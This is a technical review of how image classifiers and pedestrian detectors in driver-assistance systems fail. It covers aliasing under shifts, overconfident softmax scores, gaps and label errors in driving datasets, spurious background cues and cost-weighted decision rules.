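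Based on theory, Zhao and colleagues expected transformers to do better than convolutional networks on rare signs, and networks pretrained without labels to do very well on unclear ones. In their tests, however, the plain transformer did slightly worse than ResNet50 on rare signs, and two of the five networks pretrained without labels did worse than ResNet50 on small ones. A list of general strengths, which is all the Brunel paper offers, can therefore be a poor guide to choosing an architecture.

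The error rates may be lower than they would be on real roads. The researchers kept each image and its artificially altered copies together in either the training data or the test data. However, some of their source collections contain several frames of the same physical sign, so successive frames of one sign could still appear in both.

Evidence from outside traffic signs is mixed. Pathak (2026), in *Robust Onion*, used everyday photographs that had been made blocky to test detectors that search for objects named in a text. The convolutional detectors coped less well than the transformers unless they had received further training. Detectors that were more accurate on clean images also tended to be more robust, so part of the gap may arise because the transformers were better models overall.

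*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 classifiers on generated images with gradually increasing snow, other weather and changes of style. The ranking of the models changed with the type and strength of the disturbance. Visual state-space models, which process an image as a sequence, were more robust than both convolutional networks and transformers. Pretraining without labels helped more than pretraining with labels on a larger data set, whereas on traffic signs it helped some networks and harmed others. Because results depend so much on the test, a developer has good reason to compare candidate models on road images in the weather the function is meant for, rather than trust a ranking from everyday photographs.

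### Small networks for car chips

A car's chip rarely has room for the largest models. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) point out in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* that the limited hardware has to serve many functions at once, which restricts the choice of network and leaves less capacity for backup networks. ResNet50 needs about 4.1 billion operations for each cropped sign and, at 32 bits per weight, 102 megabytes of memory. MobileNetV3, designed for phones and similar devices, needs 0.06 billion operations and 10 megabytes.

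A small network may have too little capacity (the range of functions it can represent) to fit even its training images. This is called underfitting and, unlike overfitting, it causes a high error rate on the training set.

MobileNetV3 misclassified 19.1% of rare signs, compared with 16.2% for ResNet50, which has ten times as many weights. Both networks misclassified 7.4% of all signs. A likely reason for the difference on rare signs is that training minimises the average loss over all images. A class with 100 images out of a million contributes about a ten-thousandth of that average, so a network with little capacity reduces the average most by fitting common signs.

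The number of weights can't be the whole explanation, because ShuffleNetV2, which is slightly smaller still, misclassified only 16.7% of rare signs. A developer who has to use a small network should therefore compare several designs class by class. (Training a large network and shrinking it afterwards is another option, with risks of its own.)

LLaVA, a model with 7 billion weights that writes out the name of the sign, misclassified 5.9% of all signs. ConvNeXt did slightly better with less than a hundredth of the weights, although the researchers had trained only a small connecting part of LLaVA on the signs. CLIP's advantage would be easier to use in a car, because the texts for a fixed class list need processing only once. The image transformer would still have to run for each image, and its 17.6 billion operations are more than four times what ResNet50 needs.

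### How a shift of one pixel can change the class

Convolutional networks save computation by shrinking the image between layers. A layer with a stride of 2 computes its output only at every second position. Max pooling divides its input into small groups and keeps the largest value of each. Both drop some positions, which causes the same aliasing as carelessly resizing the image before it enters the network.

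Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, demonstrates the effect on a row of eight values:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Max pooling the striped pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the pattern moves by one position, the pairs straddle its edges and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, so the stripes vanish although the input has barely changed. Image networks commonly have five such steps, after which only a shift by a multiple of 32 pixels is certain to line up with the sampling grid again. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found this effect in VGG networks, an older convolutional design, whose accuracy peaked when the shift matched the pooling stride and dipped in between.

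Zhang's remedy is to take the maximum at every position, blur the result slightly and then discard every second value. The blur adds no learned weights. In the example, the two versions become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other. The strongest blur he tested on ImageNet made ResNet50 give the same class to two shifted copies of an image 2.1 percentage points more often, compared with 0.6 points from doubling the number of layers. Blurring also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the filter, and the strongest filter reduced the error rate on artificially degraded images from 60.6% to 58.1%.

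Zhang's blurring method did not solve the problem. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in the revised version of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that it helped little on images unlike those in the training data. For such images, a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing the predicted class. This is worrying for driver assistance because other safeguards are also least tested in unusual scenes.

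Many studies shift images cyclically, so that pixels leaving on the right reappear on the left. A real camera that turns slightly instead loses one column of the scene and gains a new one. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by moving the frame within a larger picture. They recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same after a random one-pixel shift, and how often it stayed the same under every possible one-pixel shift.

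| Network | Same class after a random shift | Same class after every shift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5% | 86.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T (small version) | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L (large version) | 97.9% | 94.4% |
| DINOv2, large-scale pretraining without labels | 97.6% | 93.5% |
| AFC, designed to withstand cyclic shifts | 99.1% | 97.3% |

Image shifts affect newer and larger networks less, but they still affect all of them. Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that needs no retraining, in which a fixed rule selects one crop of the image. The rule usually selects the same crop before and after a shift, so the network receives the same pixels both times. For DINOv2, this raised the first figure to 99.5% but lowered accuracy from 84.1% to between 82.4% and 82.7%.

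Transformers have the same weakness for a slightly different reason. Cutting an image into patches of 16 pixels amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16, so a small shift changes the contents of every patch. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) rebuilt a small transformer to avoid aliasing. After random cyclic shifts, its predicted class stayed the same for 99.2% of images, compared with 83.7% for the original. Its accuracy was practically the same, but it needed more computation. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) still describes a strict guarantee of shift invariance for convolutional networks as an open challenge.

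A sign recogniser can face larger shifts than the one pixel used in these tests. If the software enlarges a sign from 10 pixels to 224, a one-pixel error in placing the crop moves the sign by about 22 pixels in the network's input. In the tests by Shifman and Weiss, ResNet50's predicted class stayed the same for 91.6% of images after a nine-pixel shift, compared with 94.5% after a one-pixel shift.

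Most of the resulting mistakes should be scattered across frames, as with aliasing from resizing, so a majority vote can remove many of them. Aliasing probably contributes to the flickering detections that Abrecht and colleagues describe. A function that reacts to a single frame can't use a vote, but blurring before each stride is a precaution that takes little compute.

### Do activation functions matter?

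The Brunel paper spends more space on activation functions than on any other part of the architecture. It describes the most common one, ReLU, as having a threshold of 0 and a maximum of 1. The threshold is right, but the maximum is wrong. The function is

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

and has no upper limit, so an input of 7 gives an output of 7. A cap at 1 would make ReLU saturate, meaning that larger inputs would no longer change the output, and the same paragraph correctly lists the absence of saturation among its advantages.

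The paper's other warnings are accurate but mostly of historical interest. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), has a slope of at most 0.25. Training multiplies these slopes across layers, so after ten layers the sigmoids alone can shrink the correction signal to less than a millionth of its original size, and the early layers hardly learn. ReLU avoids this because its slope is 1 for positive inputs. Its slope is zero for negative inputs, so a neuron that receives only negative inputs stops learning. Leaky ReLU prevents this by using a small slope for negative inputs.

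The choice among activation functions now used in deep networks appears to matter little. When Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) designed ConvNeXt in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, they replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother function common in transformers, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 80.6%. Removing most of the activation functions from each block then raised accuracy by 0.7 points. A poor choice can still hurt performance, which dropped significantly when Michaeli and Soudry replaced GELU with a polynomial to make their transformer fully insensitive to shifts. However, ordinary validation would reveal such a drop long before the network was used in a car.

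### What the class list leaves out

Suppose a network can classify a sign only as stop, give way or no entry, and computes the raw numbers 4, 1 and 0 for a stop sign. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so softmax gives scores of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (rounded). If a sign outside the list produces raw numbers of −6, −9 and −10, which indicate little evidence for any class, the scores are again 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Softmax discards the information that all three classes fit badly because it depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. Adding a constant c to all of them multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels out.

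These errors persist from frame to frame, so voting across frames doesn't correct them. If a car passes 60,000 signs in a year and 0.5% of them aren't on the list, the recogniser could mislabel 300 signs.

The list of classes also becomes outdated as new kinds of road user appear. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many data sets, so a detector would generally class their riders as pedestrians. The wrong label may do no harm if the system brakes for both, but it matters if the software uses the class to predict movement. In two seconds, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers about 3 metres, while a scooter at 20 km/h covers about 11.

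Each added class can be confused with similar classes and needs its own training images, so adding classes does not always improve a classifier. Merging buses and lorries into one class removes a possible confusion and hardly affects emergency braking, but a speed display must distinguish a limit of 50 from a limit of 60. Developers therefore have to decide which distinctions the assistance function needs, and later rate how dangerous each remaining confusion is.

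One way to handle unlisted objects is to add an "unknown" class trained on examples of other things. This works for objects that resemble those examples. If the examples are advertisements and shop signs, a new type of road sign will probably still look more like the listed road signs. Another way is to replace softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, so that all the scores can be low at once. The raw number −6 then becomes a score of 0.002, and the software can report that no class fits. However, ordinary training doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar sign will produce low raw numbers. An object detector can also label an unlisted object "background", in which case it misses the object.

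Models that compare images with text let a developer add a class by typing its name, but this achieves little without training on sign images. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, CLIP recognised 6.6% of signs correctly when given only the names of the 454 classes, and 9.7% when given descriptions of the typical scene and the traffic rule as well. After training on sign images with the names alone, it recognised 95.5%. The wording of the class list is also a design choice that can cause mistakes. When the researchers added the descriptions to the trained model's class texts without retraining it, accuracy fell to 67.4%.

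### When scores overstate certainty

A driver-assistance function can ignore doubtful labels only if the scores reflect doubt. This property is calibration. Among all the answers with a score near 0.9, a well-calibrated network gets about 90% right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into groups by score and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy of group g − average score of group g|

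where n_g is the number of answers in the group and N the total.

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, tested a small convolutional network that had learned 14 types of traffic sign from clear images. In the heaviest simulated rain, the network classified only 57.9% of the signs correctly, and its calibration error exceeded 30%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was at least 88%. A confidence threshold that works well in clear weather would have let many of these wrong labels through. Training on simulated rain reduced the calibration error, but only to about 20% with the best methods.

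Overconfidence is common even on ordinary images. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that deeper and wider networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. They popularised a simple correction, temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers by a constant T before softmax. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the validation set. With T = 2, the raw numbers 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the scores change from 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 to 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. For a 110-layer network that sorted small pictures into 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from about 17% to about 1%.

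Temperature scaling does not correct wrong labels, because dividing the logits by T leaves the order of the classes unchanged. It only makes the top score a better basis for deciding whether to act. A T chosen on clear validation images will generally be too small for heavy rain, but the software applies the same T to both. Sämann and colleagues recommend the method as simple and effective, which is fair for familiar conditions.

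For inputs far from the training data there is a mathematical reason for concern. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up almost any input far enough drives one softmax score towards 1. A network built from ReLU and linear layers divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region its raw numbers are linear functions of the input. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between two raw numbers grows in proportion to α. With two classes and a gap of 3α, the top score is

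1 / (1 + exp(−3α))

which is 0.95 for α = 1, 0.998 for α = 2 and 0.9999 for α = 3. Leaky ReLU has the same property. Dividing by a fixed temperature only means that α has to be larger before the score approaches 1.

Camera pixels have a maximum value, so no real image can be infinitely far from the training data, and the proof doesn't establish how often a car's classifier will make confident mistakes. It does show that a standard ReLU network does not necessarily become less certain as its input becomes stranger. A high softmax score is therefore no evidence that the object belongs to any of the network's classes, and detecting unfamiliar inputs on the road requires a separate check.

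## Which gaps in the training data lead to mistakes on the road?

The data that developers collect largely determines how often a car meets objects and conditions its classifier was not trained on. Abrecht and colleagues argue that some gaps will always remain, because a function's operational design domain (ODD) varies practically without limit and developers can only sample it. Developers can still influence where those gaps are.

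### Why no data set covers an ODD

Each type of condition in an ODD multiplies the number of combinations that the training data would have to cover. Suppose a developer wants images of 211 kinds of German traffic sign in four kinds of light, five kinds of weather, at five distances and in four states of wear. That makes 84,400 combinations, or 1.7 million images at 20 per combination. Including five types of road raises the total to 8.4 million images, which still leaves out stickers, shadows and bent poles.

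Filtering a real data set by two or three conditions leaves few images. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, labelled pedestrians in 8,311 images from well-known driving data sets. They could judge the weather in 4,077 images, of which only 277 showed rain, and they found too little fog and snow to analyse. They labelled 591 children, about 70 of whom were in night scenes. If rain was as common in those scenes as in the rest, the collection contains about five children in the rain at night. That is far too few to train a network to detect such children, or to estimate how many it misses.

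Collecting more data at random fills these gaps slowly. If a situation arises once in a million kilometres on average, test cars have to drive about 3 million kilometres for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. But if there are a thousand kinds of situation this rare, an ordinary car that covers 15,000 kilometres a year meets about 15 of them in that time. Statisticians use the term "heavy tail" for this pattern, in which events that are individually rare are together too frequent to neglect. Some are severe, and a rare, severe event can carry as much risk as a mild one that happens every day.

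### How an average hides a rare class

The pedestrian labels show how little a rare class affects an overall result. Li and colleagues tested eight detectors, including Faster R-CNN, a widely used general object detector. The number of missed pedestrians in the table is calculated from Faster R-CNN's reported miss rates.

| Group | Labelled pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 1,023 | 5.2% |
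| Children | 591 | 154 | 26.1% |
| All | 20,115 | 1,177 | 5.9% |

The detector misses more than a quarter of the children, but a developer who looked only at the last row would not notice, because the detector finds 94% of pedestrians overall. Even if it missed every child, the overall miss rate would rise only to 8.0%.

Rare classes are also harder to learn, because they contribute little to the average loss and their examples vary little. If all 30 training images of a sign show it clean and in sunshine, the network cannot learn from them that dirt and shade do not change the sign's meaning.

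### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. The average miss rates were 43.9% for children and 23.8% for adults, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set. The four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians missed children 1.3 to 1.5 times as often as adults. The four general detectors missed far fewer people overall, but they missed children three to five times as often as adults.

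Part of this gap probably comes from children's smaller size rather than from a shortage of children in the training data. The 60-degree camera from the earlier example has a focal length of 1,663 pixels. If the detector needs a pedestrian to be 50 pixels tall, it can detect a 1.75-metre adult from 58 metres away, but a 1.2-metre child only from 40 metres. At 50 km/h, the car covers the difference in 1.3 seconds. More training images of children would not remove this delay, but a higher input resolution would shorten it.

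The study became known for a different finding in its first version, that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. King's College London publicised the result in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* and blamed training data that contains more light-skinned people. The revised version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, gives average miss rates of 29.7% for dark skin and 30.2% for light skin. The three detectors that showed a significant gap all missed light-skinned pedestrians more often.

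The gap in night scenes also reversed between versions. The detectors did worse on dark-skinned pedestrians by 9.9 points in the first version, but worse on light-skinned pedestrians by 3.2 points in the revised one, a gap that is not significant. Both versions list the same 3,513 skin-tone labels, so the change presumably comes from how the researchers ran or scored the detectors.

The evidence that detectors perform differently by age is much more consistent than the evidence for a skin-tone gap. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites two earlier studies in which detectors did worse on darker skin, but argues that small collections of real photographs cannot separate such effects from confounding factors. Distance is one such factor, since a group that happens to stand further from the camera will look harder to detect. For gender, Li and colleagues found practically no difference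 by day, but at night the miss rate was 3.4 points higher for women than for men.

Some weaknesses have little to do with rarity. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people with straight elbows, although three quarters of the pedestrians had them. They also did worse on people with parallel legs and on people seen from the side. Errors on side views are dangerous because a car usually sees a crossing pedestrian from the side.

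Detectors missed more pedestrians when the legs were hidden than when the face was. For ALFNet, a detector built for pedestrians, the miss rate was about 29 points higher when the left ankle was hidden and about 4 points higher when the nose was hidden. For Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate of the eight detectors, the differences were about 6 and 2.5 points. Parked cars hide the lower body, so developers looking for the gaps that matter for emergency braking should measure misses by posture and visibility as well as counting the pedestrians in the training set.

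### Missing and wrong labels

Objects left unlabeled in the training images can cause a detector to miss similar objects later. During training, a detector normally treats any unlabeled part of an image as background. If annotators overlooked a car, the network learns to treat something that looks like a car as background.

The size of the effect depends on which objects annotators overlook. Suppose a share q of cars with a similar appearance has no label. For a score p, the average cross-entropy over these cars is

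−(1 − q) ln(p) − q ln(1 − p)

and it is lowest at p = 1 − q. If annotators overlooked 10% of all cars at random, the best score for a car falls from 1 to 0.9, which does no harm when the threshold is 0.5. But if they skipped 60% of the distant, half-hidden cars, the network learns to give such cars a score of about 0.4. It then misses them in frame after frame.

Audits suggest that annotators do skip objects in this systematic way. The most thorough audit is *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), which covers two driving data sets, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two collections of everyday photographs. Annotators searched each image repeatedly for objects, others drew a box around each one, and at least 11 people then judged each object's class. The table compares the original driving labels with the new ones. Each figure is a percentage of the original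 number of labels.

| Data set and objects counted | Missing | Badly placed box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all objects | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, clear objects at least 40 pixels tall | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, all objects | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, clear objects at least 40 pixels tall | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The high figure for KITTI needs some care because the audit counts as missing the objects in regions that the dataset's makers deliberately left unlabelled and marked "don't care". A smaller recheck, in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), also found many missing labels. In 97 KITTI images, it added 430 boxes to the original 566 and removed 41. All but five of the new boxes contained cars, mostly distant or hidden ones.

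Large, clear objects, which are the most likely to matter for braking, have far fewer missing labels. But an earlier audit, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025), found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed. Many of the unlabeled pedestrians were small, though a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car can also be close.

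Labels affect test results as well as training. The detector YOLOv8-L, trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 74.7 on those labels and 26.7 on the corrected ones. Missing labels alone should lower the score only to about 47, even if the detector found none of the added objects, because the original labels make up 63% of the corrected total. The rest of the drop probably comes from differences in how tightly annotators drew the boxes. On Cityscapes, the same type of detector scored higher on the corrected labels, 44.4 instead of 38.1, so incomplete labels can make a detector look either better or worse than it is.

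Wrong classes are rarer than missing objects but harder to remove. Experts who checked samples found wrong classes in about 3.4% of KITTI's original labels and 3.5% of the corrected ones, each with a margin of error of more than two percentage points. A perfect classifier would appear to have an error rate of around 3% on such a test set. A developer needs considerably more accurate labels to confirm that a sign recogniser misreads fewer than 1% of signs.

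Relabelling everything to the standard of the 2025 audit takes annotators nearly four minutes per box. Software can narrow the search by flagging places where a detector and the labels disagree, but the tools tested in that audit missed up to 66% of the errors. In the 2026 audit, the simplest method, reviewing the detector's supposed false alarms in order of their scores, worked best. On Cityscapes it found 44% of the label errors, and 28% of the places it flagged contained one. According to the 2025 audit, hasty corrections can also introduce more errors than they remove.

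### Accidental cues

Networks learn whatever distinguishes the classes in the training images, which may not be the object. If 95% of the pickup trucks in a training set stand on dirt tracks and 95% of the saloon cars stand in city streets, a network can classify 95% of the vehicles correctly from the ground alone. Such a network would classify a pickup truck in a city street as a saloon car. A test set from the same source would not reveal the problem, because it would contain the same correlation.

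*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests such a case with synthetic images in which four vehicle types are misleadingly linked to four environments (urban, highway, rural and off-road). Most of the standard training methods meant to prevent this kind of error failed almost completely. The only existing method that did well was given exact vehicle outlines. The paper's own method, which learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings and then swaps the background, matched the best existing method in overall accuracy.

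Real driving data rarely link class and background so tightly, so these results show how bad the problem can get rather than how common it is. The risk is greatest for small objects. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) varied the size, position and background of objects in everyday photographs. Most of the networks they tested relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the centre of the image, as a distant pedestrian at the roadside would be.

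Cropping an image tightly around a sign reduces the background in a sign recogniser's input but does not remove it completely. Signs for 120 km/h stand next to crash barriers, and signs for 30 km/h stand next to houses. A network that has learned this association may misread a 30 km/h sign at motorway roadworks, where a wrong limit can do the most harm.

A common remedy is resampling, which shows the network the underrepresented combinations more often. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) cites earlier work that found it a strong baseline. However, resampling requires somebody to have noticed and labelled the cue, and it can't create a combination that the data lack, such as a 30 km/h sign on a motorway when no training image shows one.

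### Signs from other countries

Traffic signs look similar across much of Europe, and an Austrian driver can usually understand a German sign at first sight. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) tested whether neural networks can too. They took photographs of 14 signs on Austrian motorways and replaced the symbols with 24 current Austrian ones, their German counterparts and a proposed new Austrian design. They then added the same blur, noise or rain to all three versions, so the images differed only in the symbol.

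The researchers trained 108 networks on the resulting 756,000 images. The networks performed poorly on symbols in a design they had not been trained on. The test was harsher than normal practice because each network learned only one design, while a carmaker would usually train on signs from several countries. But the weather, the camera and the sign's shape stayed the same, so the experiment shows that a slightly different drawing of a lorry or a bicycle was enough to cause mistakes.

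Including both designs in the training data should remove most of these errors, but it does not help with signs that exist in only one country. Four of the 24 Austrian classes had no German equivalent, and the researchers had to assemble or borrow symbols for them. A recogniser built for its home market has no class for such signs when the car crosses the border.

### Synthetic images

Developers can generate images of signs that are too rare to photograph in sufficient numbers or not yet on the roads. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) provides 500 images for each of 211 German sign classes, including some published only in 2020. A network trained on more than 200 worn signs first adds dirt and scratches to a clean drawing. Software then places the sign in a three-dimensional scene under one of 327 lighting environments, and finally imitates camera faults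 such as motion blur, noise and demosaicing errors.

This effort is meant to avoid a new kind of accidental cue. A simpler method pastes drawings of signs onto photographs, but Sielemann and colleagues point out that networks can then learn to recognise the edges of the pasted area. Signs without dirt or wear also make the task too easy. However, earlier research they cite found that networks trained on synthetic images could recognise makes and models of car about as well as networks trained on real photographs.

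The synthetic images still differ from real ones. They do not simulate the reflective surface that makes a sign light up in headlights, so a network trained only on these images might do worse at night than in daylight tests. The method for adding wear cannot handle grey as a sign colour, which rules out some German signs. The benchmark of real images that the researchers use to check realism covers only 43 of the 211 classes. To test the other 168, which include the new signs where synthetic images are most useful, a developer would have to collect at least a small set of real photographs.

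### A change of camera

When a carmaker reuses training data from an older car model, the new car may have a different camera, even if it drives on the same roads. If the new lens covers 100 degrees instead of 60 and the image is still 1,920 pixels wide, the focal length falls from 1,663 to about 806 pixels. A sign that covered 20 pixels at 50 metres then covers about 10, so small signs appear more often than they did in the training data. Colours, noise and sharpness also change. Even two cars of the same model differ, and Willers and colleagues recommend that developers allow for camera mounting tolerances. With the 60-degree lens, a tilt of one degree moves the whole image by about 29 pixels.

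Neither Bosch paper measures the effect of a new camera. The pedestrian tests by Li and colleagues give indirect evidence of it, because all the pedestrians with skin-tone labels come from BDD100k, an American data set, while most of the others come from European ones. The table gives the range of miss rates in daylight.

| Type of detector | Adults, all data sets | People with skin-tone labels, BDD100k |
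|---|---|---|
| Four general detectors | 5% to 13% | 3% to 7% |
| Four pedestrian-specific detectors | 27% to 35% | 37% to 60% |

The BDD100k pedestrians were somewhat easier than average for the general detectors to detect, so harder images alone do not explain why the specialised detectors missed many more people there. A likely explanation is that the specialised detectors had been trained on a narrower range of street scenes. But the cameras, streets and image processing all changed at once, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the increase was due to the camera. Training on data from several cameras is a sensible precaution, and Abrecht and colleagues regard it as a natural form of augmentation.

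### When the road changes after training

A recogniser can become less accurate without any change to its software. Suppose a country introduces a sign that the network always misreads, and a car passes 60,000 signs a year. The new sign causes six mistakes a year when it makes up 0.01% of the signs the car passes, and 600 when its share rises to 1%.

Seasons, fashions, new vehicles and ageing sensors also make the images differ from the training data, but they need different responses. Snow and winter coats return every year, so a developer can cover them in advance by collecting data for twelve months in the right regions. An ageing sensor changes gradually, and a developer can imitate the expected wear in the training images. New signs and vehicle types appear on no fixed schedule, so carmakers depend on information from cars already on the road. ISO 21448 requires carmakers to keep monitoring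 for new risks after release.

A fleet of customer cars finds rare cases much faster than test cars. If a type of sign appears once in 100,000 kilometres, a test car that drives 100,000 kilometres a year passes it about once a year. A fleet of 10,000 customer cars, each driving 15,000 kilometres a year, passes it about 1,500 times. The cars cannot upload everything they record, so software selects what to send. It might save a short clip when the classifier's top score is low, when the speed limit read by the camera differs from the one on the map, or when the driver brakes hard and the system has detected nothing. Annotators label the clips, and developers add them to the training set for the next version.

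When a carmaker collects training images from its customers' cars, the rule for selecting images determines which gaps the new data can fill. A rule that selects images with low confidence scores misses confident mistakes, including many on signs outside the class list. Comparing the camera's reading with a map, another sensor or the driver's behaviour can catch some of these mistakes. The cars also record only the places where their owners drive, so a carmaker with few customers in the mountains will collect few images of snow-covered signs.

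### What happens to the other classes

Adding images of a rare class makes the network quicker to choose that class, including when it is wrong. Suppose two signs look alike at a distance, and the rare one accounts for a share π of the pair. If a blurred image fits the rare sign L times as well as the common one, the probability that it shows the rare sign is

πL / (πL + 1 − π)

With π = 0.01 and L = 3, this comes to about 0.03, so "common sign" is by far the better answer. If the developer repeats the images of the rare sign until both signs appear equally often in training, π becomes 0.5 and the network learns a score of 0.75. It then labels such images as the rare sign and is wrong about 97% of the time.

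This shift can be worth accepting. An emergency braking system that slightly over-reports children may still be safer, provided that later frames filter out most of the false alarms, but a speed display gains nothing from reporting rare limits that are not there. Developers can undo the shift after training by multiplying each score by the class's real share, dividing it by the class's share in the training data and rescaling the scores to sum to 1. This requires knowing the real shares, which differ between a motorway and a village.

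Even with the correction, a network trained on repeated images may also memorise their backgrounds, since a hundred photographs shown fifty times each still contain only a hundred backgrounds. Targeted collection costs more but adds new backgrounds, weather and degrees of wear. Abrecht and colleagues caution that adding data for underrepresented cases can affect performance on other cases in ways that ordinary tests do not reveal. After each addition, a developer should therefore compare the old and new networks class by class, especially on the common signs that most resemble the rare one.

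## How do loss functions, augmentation and other training settings change the mistakes?

Repeating the images of a rare sign makes mistakes on that sign count for more during training. A developer can get much the same effect by changing the loss function instead.

### What cross-entropy ignores

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the score the network gives the correct class. If a pedestrian gets a score of 0.2 for "person", the loss is −ln(0.2), or about 1.6, whether the remaining 0.8 went to "cyclist" or to "road".

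The simplest correction gives each class a weight ω:

loss = −ω_k ln(p_k)

With a weight of 10 for people, the loss for the pedestrian rises to 16, but it is still the same for "cyclist" and "road". To separate the two, the developer needs a table of costs, with an entry C(j, k) for labelling an object of class k as class j. The loss for an object of class k can then be the expected cost, summed over all labels j:

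loss = Σ C(j, k) p_j

If the penalty is 100 for classifying a pedestrian as "road" and 5 for classifying one as "cyclist", a score of 0.8 for the wrong class adds 80 to the loss in the first case and 4 in the second.

Loss weights can also differ between members of the same class. In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024) weighted each pedestrian by an estimate of how critical that pedestrian was to safety. They trained two detectors on the nuScenes driving dataset and reported that the detectors missed fewer critical pedestrians and did no worse on the others.

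Like repeated images, a weighted loss inflates the scores of the favoured class. Suppose a share r of similar-looking image regions contains a person, and the weight for people is ω. The average loss is then lowest when the network gives these regions a "person" score of

ωr / (ωr + 1 − r)

With r = 0.2 and ω = 100, the score is 0.96, although only one region in five contains a person. Any function that uses the score as a probability will overestimate the chance that a person is present. The developer can avoid this by training with ordinary cross-entropy and weighting the errors only when the software assigns a label.

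### Choosing the label with the lowest expected cost

Suppose the network gives a region 0.2 for "person" and 0.8 for "road". Missing a person costs 100, a false alarm costs 1, and the scores are accurate. The expected costs are

"road": 0.2 × 100 = 20

"person": 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

"Person" is therefore the better output, even though "road" has the higher score. In general, "person" is the cheaper label whenever its score exceeds

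cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which is 1/101 here, or about 0.01.

Choosing the label with the lower expected penalty can cause needless braking. Suppose an hour of driving produces 100 regions with "person" scores between 0.01 and 0.5, averaging 0.03, and three of them contain people. Software that chooses labels this way finds all three people, whom it would otherwise have missed, but raises 97 false alarms. Under the assumed penalties this is an improvement, because it avoids a penalty of 300 for the misses and adds only 97 for the false alarms. But a driver whose car braked for no reason 97 times in an hour would switch the function off, and then it would protect nobody. A realistic penalty for false alarms has to include that, as well as the danger of a rear-end collision.

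Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, measured the trade-off on Cityscapes street scenes. They used a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, and changed only the costs. One set of costs favoured other road users, especially pedestrians, and another favoured the safety and comfort of the car's passengers. The figures here, calculated from their results, are for the part of the image that usually shows the road.

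| Costs | Person pixels missed | False "person" pixels per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring other road users | 0.2% | 143 |
| Equal for all mistakes | 5.0% | 11 |
| Favouring the car's passengers | 29.9% | 5 |

The costs that favour other road users cut missed pixels by a factor of 26 compared with equal costs, but multiplied false ones by 13. The researchers set both cost tables ad hoc, so the figures show how much costs can change the results, but not which costs to use. They also point out that a developer who simply picks the class with the highest score has already chosen equal costs.

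*Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a related rule that doesn't need penalties set by hand. It divides each class's score at each position in the image by the share of training images that show the class there. The paper's Volkswagen data contain about 115 times as many pixels of drivable road as of people, so on average the rule penalizes missing a pixel of a person roughly 115 times as heavily as missing a pixel of road.

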